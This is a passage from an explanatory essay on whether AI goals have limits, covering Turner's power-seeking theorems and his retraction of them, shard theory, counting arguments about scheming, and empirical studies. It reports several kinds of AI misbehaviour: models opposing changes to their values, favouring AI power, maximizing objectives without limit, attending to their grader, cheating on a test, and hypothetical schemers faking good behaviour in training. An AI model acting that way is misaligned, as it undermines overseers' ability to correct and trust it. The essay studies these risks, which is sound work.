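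His reply works only if the AI predicts correctly and diamonds dominate its decisions when it reflects. He and Soares disagreed about what the final goal would contain, but both expected the shards to merge, which matters more for the question of limits. A reader asked whether agents with shards would eventually become something like expected-utility maximizers. Turner said that a wide range of them would, though he called this "a somewhat mild statement". In his view, a utility function is a measure that an agent makes for its own use. An agent that cared about dogs and diamonds wouldn't choose one that led it to fill half the universe with dog-like squiggles and the other half with diamond-like ones, because it would foresee this and dislike it. The reader answered that shards might lead an agent to choose badly, that a function that suited the AI might not suit us, and that competition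 might push AIs to become optimizers before they were ready.

Merging an agent's values into one function doesn't by itself make its demands unlimited. If the function adds up the old values and each has a ceiling, the total has a ceiling too, and the agent can maximize it without endlessly needing more. A single value without a ceiling would remove that limit, so a lot depends on which values survive. Another reader suspected that reflection would favour shards closely tied to planning, such as one for seeking power, over urges like wanting ice cream when it is in sight. If that is right, the values most closely tied to a context would be the most likely to disappear.

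### Tests on trained networks

The clearest evidence for contextual values comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised. It studied a small network, with 3.5 million parameters, that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

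Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used only three distances in the maze predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the number of steps to it. That would be odd if the outcome depended only on the length of the walk, but it fits the idea that seeing cheese nearby activates a cheese-seeking influence.

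The researchers then looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels at a layer halfway through track where the cheese is. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. It changed in only 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. By raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, they could often steer the network towards a place they chose. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

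This is good evidence that one network can have more than one goal and that the situation affects which it pursues. It can't show whether either goal has a limit, because each training maze had only one piece of cheese and ended when the network reached it.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 large language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models' choices also fitted a single utility function better than smaller models' choices did. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest picked the option ranked highest by their fitted utility function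 just over 60% of the time.

These results count against the idea that a model is a loose collection of unrelated impulses. They are weaker evidence against shard theory, because nearly all the answers came from one kind of situation, a forced choice between two short descriptions. A model might have consistent preferences when making such choices and act on different ones while writing code or running a business.

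The same experiments give rare evidence of how value grows with quantity. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models to compare different amounts of a good, such as numbers of lives saved in a given country, and found that a logarithmic curve often fitted very well. This matches the middle row of the table above, where each extra unit adds less value but always adds some. The goods weren't resources for the model's own use, however, so the curve doesn't show how much computing power or money a model would want. The results on power itself were mixed. Models of every size moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, while larger models mostly disliked coercive power, with some exceptions. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, as one would expect of agents that want to protect their goals.

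In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined mistakes instead of preferences. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into bias, which is consistent across runs, and variance, which changes from run to run. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on programming and on questions about science and AI safety.

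The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more incoherent. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

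A model can score as highly incoherent even when it is nearly always right. Under the squared-error version of the measure, a model that gives the same wrong answer all 30 times scores 0, while one that is right 27 times and gives that wrong answer 3 times scores 0.9. The finding is a reason to doubt that these models consistently pursue hidden goals over long tasks. But an agent that makes erratic mistakes may still aim for as much as it can get, even if it gets it less reliably.

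The most direct test of limits is whether models stop at the right amount. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models have the runaway tendencies that people feared in older reinforcement learning agents. It used long simulations with very simple observations. Some involved homeostasis, in which a quantity should stay near a target and too much is as undesirable as too little. In others, the model had to balance several objectives that could each grow without limit.

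The summary by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta says that the runaway problem clearly does occur in language models. The models sometimes switched to maximizing one objective without limit, even when the task included a target to stay near or other objectives to balance. This is evidence against the hope that models trained on human text will have picked up a human sense of "enough". But the limits came from the task's instructions, so the failures may reflect trouble following instructions over a long run rather than the models' own tendency to maximize. All three language-model studies used models from 2025 or earlier, which are much weaker than the agents of late 2026.

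## 2019–2026: How Turner came to reject the use made of his theorems

Experiments have not yet shown how many resources trained models would try to acquire for themselves. A proof that most goals require power would make up for some of that missing evidence, and many readers thought Turner had provided one. He began to qualify the claim almost at once, and by 2024 he was calling it irrelevant.

### Early corrections

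In December 2019 Turner presented his first results in a post whose title described power-seeking as "provably" convergent. Two alignment researchers, Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, pointed out that he had read too much into one theorem. Turner agreed the same month in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, using Shah's example of a student who can go straight to college or first attend a trade school that still allows college afterwards. Trade school leaves more careers open, but it is usually a detour, like going north in the small environment from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

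The theorem linked how much power a set of options contributes with how likely it is that one of those options is optimal. Turner had already used that likelihood to calculate the contribution, so he called the relationship "a bit tautological". The proofs were still correct, but he wrote that the theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought", and he hoped to find a more general one.

A year later he reported that the general claim is false. He rewrote the post as *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (MDPs are Markov decision processes), with "often" in place of "provably", and included a case where a dead end is optimal more often than a path to a further choice. (The post gives the dead end a 91% chance of being optimal, but Turner's formula works out at about 51%.)

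John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post and raised a problem that matters more for the question of resources. Turner's model treats each state of the world as a single object without parts, which makes it hard to describe two agents competing for the same fuel, or an agent that cares about one place and ignores another. Wentworth compared the real world to a real-time strategy game, where a player who wants to control the later stages must first control a few stocks of resources. He thought this explains why agents with different goals compete for the same things, and Turner told him he was right.

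Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, objected to studying optimal policies at all. An optimal policy for anything like the real world would take infinite computing power, and Ngo thought it resembled intelligence no more than a cheat sheet resembles skill. He added that the goals an agent learns may look nothing like the reward function. Neural networks might, for example, be good at learning rules of conduct and bad at learning to plan. Turner defended his theorems as a first approximation, like treating a cow as a sphere to work out how it rolls downhill. He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right" and that not listening to him had been "a serious error". Turner still found the theorems interesting, but as results about a utility function inside an agent that plans, not about the reward function that trains it.

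### "Practically irrelevant to alignment"

That distinction explains why Turner treated his two papers differently in 2023. When he introduced the retargetability paper on his website, he wrote that he was far more excited about shard theory. He had hesitated to share the result because it might encourage misguided worries about utility maximization. But he thought the paper revealed something about agents that choose plans based on, for example, how many diamonds the plans lead to. He recommended it over the earlier paper for explaining power-seeking to machine learning researchers, because it "actually has a shot" at applying to realistic agents. He wrote that the earlier paper made the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal "super strongly".

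On 16 May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of the original post. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do, and that he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his essay on reward. He also credited the follow-up paper with treating reward more realistically.

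By March 2024 he no longer made an exception for the follow-up paper. In a memo titled *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), he described himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both papers as examples. He also wrote that he had wasted thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

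### Why counting doesn't predict what training produces

The memo is mainly about a different counting argument, about scheming, which the researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own aims. According to the argument, an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning high reward is part of its plan. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith himself preferred a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways for training to end in scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight.

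Turner answered with an example from a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, his collaborator on shard theory. Caballero and colleagues had trained a neural network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, such problems, and each answer is one of 19,999 possible sums. There are therefore 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign one of these sums to every problem, a number with more than 430 million digits. The network saw only 992 problems in training. Fixing the answers to those problems shortens the number by about 4,300 digits, so it still has more than 430 million.

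Almost all of the remaining functions fail outside the 992 training problems. One picked at random has a one in 19,999 chance of getting each of the other problems right, so it would solve only about 5,000 of nearly 100 million. The network nevertheless learned to generalize to problems it hadn't seen. Counting functions would have led us to expect it to memorize the 992 and fail at nearly all the rest, so the count doesn't predict what training produces.

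Neural networks can represent the useless functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5% on new data, even though the bad solutions lay close by.

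Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many settings of those parameters can produce the same function. Suppose a tiny network has 100 possible settings, of which 98 add correctly and the other two each produce a different wrong function. Wrong functions outnumber the right one by two to one, but a setting picked at random adds correctly 98% of the time. Real training doesn't pick settings at random, so even counting settings would give only a first estimate of what training produces. Turner's theorems have the same weakness, since they count goals without showing how likely training is to produce each one.

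A network that has memorized its training problems will fail on new ones, but a schemer would pass any test on which it had reason to behave well. The success of neural networks on new problems therefore shows that training need not find a kind of network just because there are more of that kind, but it isn't evidence that schemers are rare. Turner accepted that he hadn't shown scheming to be impossible, but wrote that its probability "plummets substantially" without the counting argument. One reader pointed out that this is true only for someone whose estimate rested mainly on that argument.

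### Hubinger's reply

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who had made counting arguments for scheming himself, agreed that one can't validly count functions, but said his own arguments had always counted parameter settings or computer programs. He gave the example of data points that lie on a line. He said there is a huge number of ways to implement the line, since one can take the simplest program that draws it and keep adding useless code. He therefore rejected the argument that a learner will memorize the points because there are many ways to memorize them and only one way to implement the line.

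As a made-up example, suppose every program is 100 bits long. If the rule for the line takes up 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs contain the rule. If a table of the data takes up 70 bits, only 30 are left, so at most 2^30 programs memorize the data, however much they differ on other points. Programs that contain the rule therefore outnumber those that memorize by a factor of at least 2^50. For scheming, the argument depends on whether a schemer takes fewer bits to specify than an honest AI does.

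Turner added his answer to the memo on 5 March 2024. If Hubinger was counting parameter settings, Turner didn't see how he could, because Hubinger agreed that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to count them. If Hubinger was using the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical scheme that gives shorter programs more weight, Turner thought the argument was even weaker than one that counts functions, because counting functions at least has something to do with neural networks. He invited Hubinger and others to set out a better argument, and considered the matter settled until they did.

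Hubinger is right that the addition example doesn't refute a count of settings. But he didn't produce such a count for a realistic network, and he said he had no airtight argument that deception is likely. This leaves the probability of scheming unknown, which doesn't establish Turner's view that it is low. One reader who agreed with most of the memo put the chance at about 5% and didn't find that very reassuring.

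### What Turner still feared in 2024

Turner's claim in the memo was narrower than its title suggests. He thought it implausible that developers would produce a schemer just by training ever larger networks on text and then lightly adjusting them with human feedback. He explicitly excluded systems trained to act autonomously. A reader asked about a system trained for a very long time, in rich environments that reward results, until it learned to pursue outcomes in many different situations. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce broad agency. He added that it still wasn't obvious to him that it would lead to disaster by default.

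That exception matters more now. In 2024, another reader already doubted that the leading models' training was "light", since it probably included a good deal of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. OpenAI's o3, whose attention to its grader grew so much during reinforcement learning, is even further from the systems Turner was defending.

He also listed four dangers that he did take seriously:

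- people turning AIs into agents with added software and instructing them to complete large projects
- competition pushing companies to automate economic decisions
- governments misusing AI
- power and wealth collecting in opaque automated systems and in the hands of their owners

None of these requires an AI to have developed an unlimited goal in training. If someone tells an obedient agent to make as much money as possible, the unlimited demand comes from the instruction. Turner still wanted developers to test for scheming and supported rules under which signs of autonomous power-seeking would trigger specific countermeasures. In September 2024 he wrote that he was no longer so gloomy about the technical side of alignment and that most of the risk he saw came from misuse.

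### From useful to catastrophic

In June 2026 the philosopher David Thorstad criticized the theorems on different grounds. He distinguished three claims that people often conflate as "instrumental convergence": that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and Thorstad argued that the leading arguments do not establish it.

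Thorstad wrote that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is close to shard theory's picture of an agent with many values, and it has the same weakness, because the restraint depends on which values the agent has. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that an agent would lack these values.

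He also objected that the theorems don't address whether an AI would want to disempower humanity in the first place. If it already wanted to, its reluctance to be switched off would make it harder to stop. But that reluctance doesn't show that it wants to disempower anyone, since an agent can also keep its options open in order to save whales.

Another of his objections is that if counting states predicted what agents want, the danger would be easy to fix. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. In the toy case, where the other outcomes are A, B and C, replacing "off" with nine such states gives 12 outcomes, nine of them in Dreamland. The best outcome is then in Dreamland for three quarters of the possible rankings of the outcomes, so most agents would choose to go there.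 If this fix would fail because a sophisticated agent would see that one dream is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want.

A defender of the theorems could accept the second option and reply that an AI's goals will probably concern the outside world, where outcomes do differ. This reasonable reply is a claim about which goals AIs will have, and counting rearrangements can't support it.

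Thorstad made the same point about people. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes someone who would rather rob her than help her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to rearrange the numbers so that he favors crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal.

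Thorstad has little evidence on whether an AI's training resembles a decent upbringing. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. The refusal shows that the model can give the right answer, but not that it would act on it. The model in METR's test usually cheated even when asked not to.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar had tried to extend Turner's results to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns a random one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under this and some other simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent will probably avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This improves on counting every possible goal, because it rules out those that conflict with training.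 But the addition example casts doubt on the assumption that the goal is chosen at random. A vast number of functions also fit the 992 training problems, and training doesn't choose among them at random.

Christian Tarsney gave a more qualified defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He concluded that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not help much with prediction. Without knowing what an agent wants, one often can't say which of two options, such as money or a good reputation, gives it more power. He thought the claim more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. If he is right, evidence from today's weaker systems may understate how much power a far more capable one would seek.

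### One in three

In 2026, the year he left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, Turner publicly estimated a high risk from AI. In a *Guardian* essay on 14 September, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. In New Delhi on 23 October, he gave the same odds of AI killing humanity within ten years, and called the figure intuitive.

The two estimates describe different events. An AI could take over without killing everyone, or take over after the ten years are up. If both figures were exact, and killing everyone counts as a takeover, every takeover would have to kill everyone within a decade. It makes more sense to read them as two expressions of the same level of worry.

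An intuitive estimate doesn't depend on the theorems, and someone can believe in a danger while rejecting a bad argument for it. Turner's May 2023 note is still at the top of the original post.
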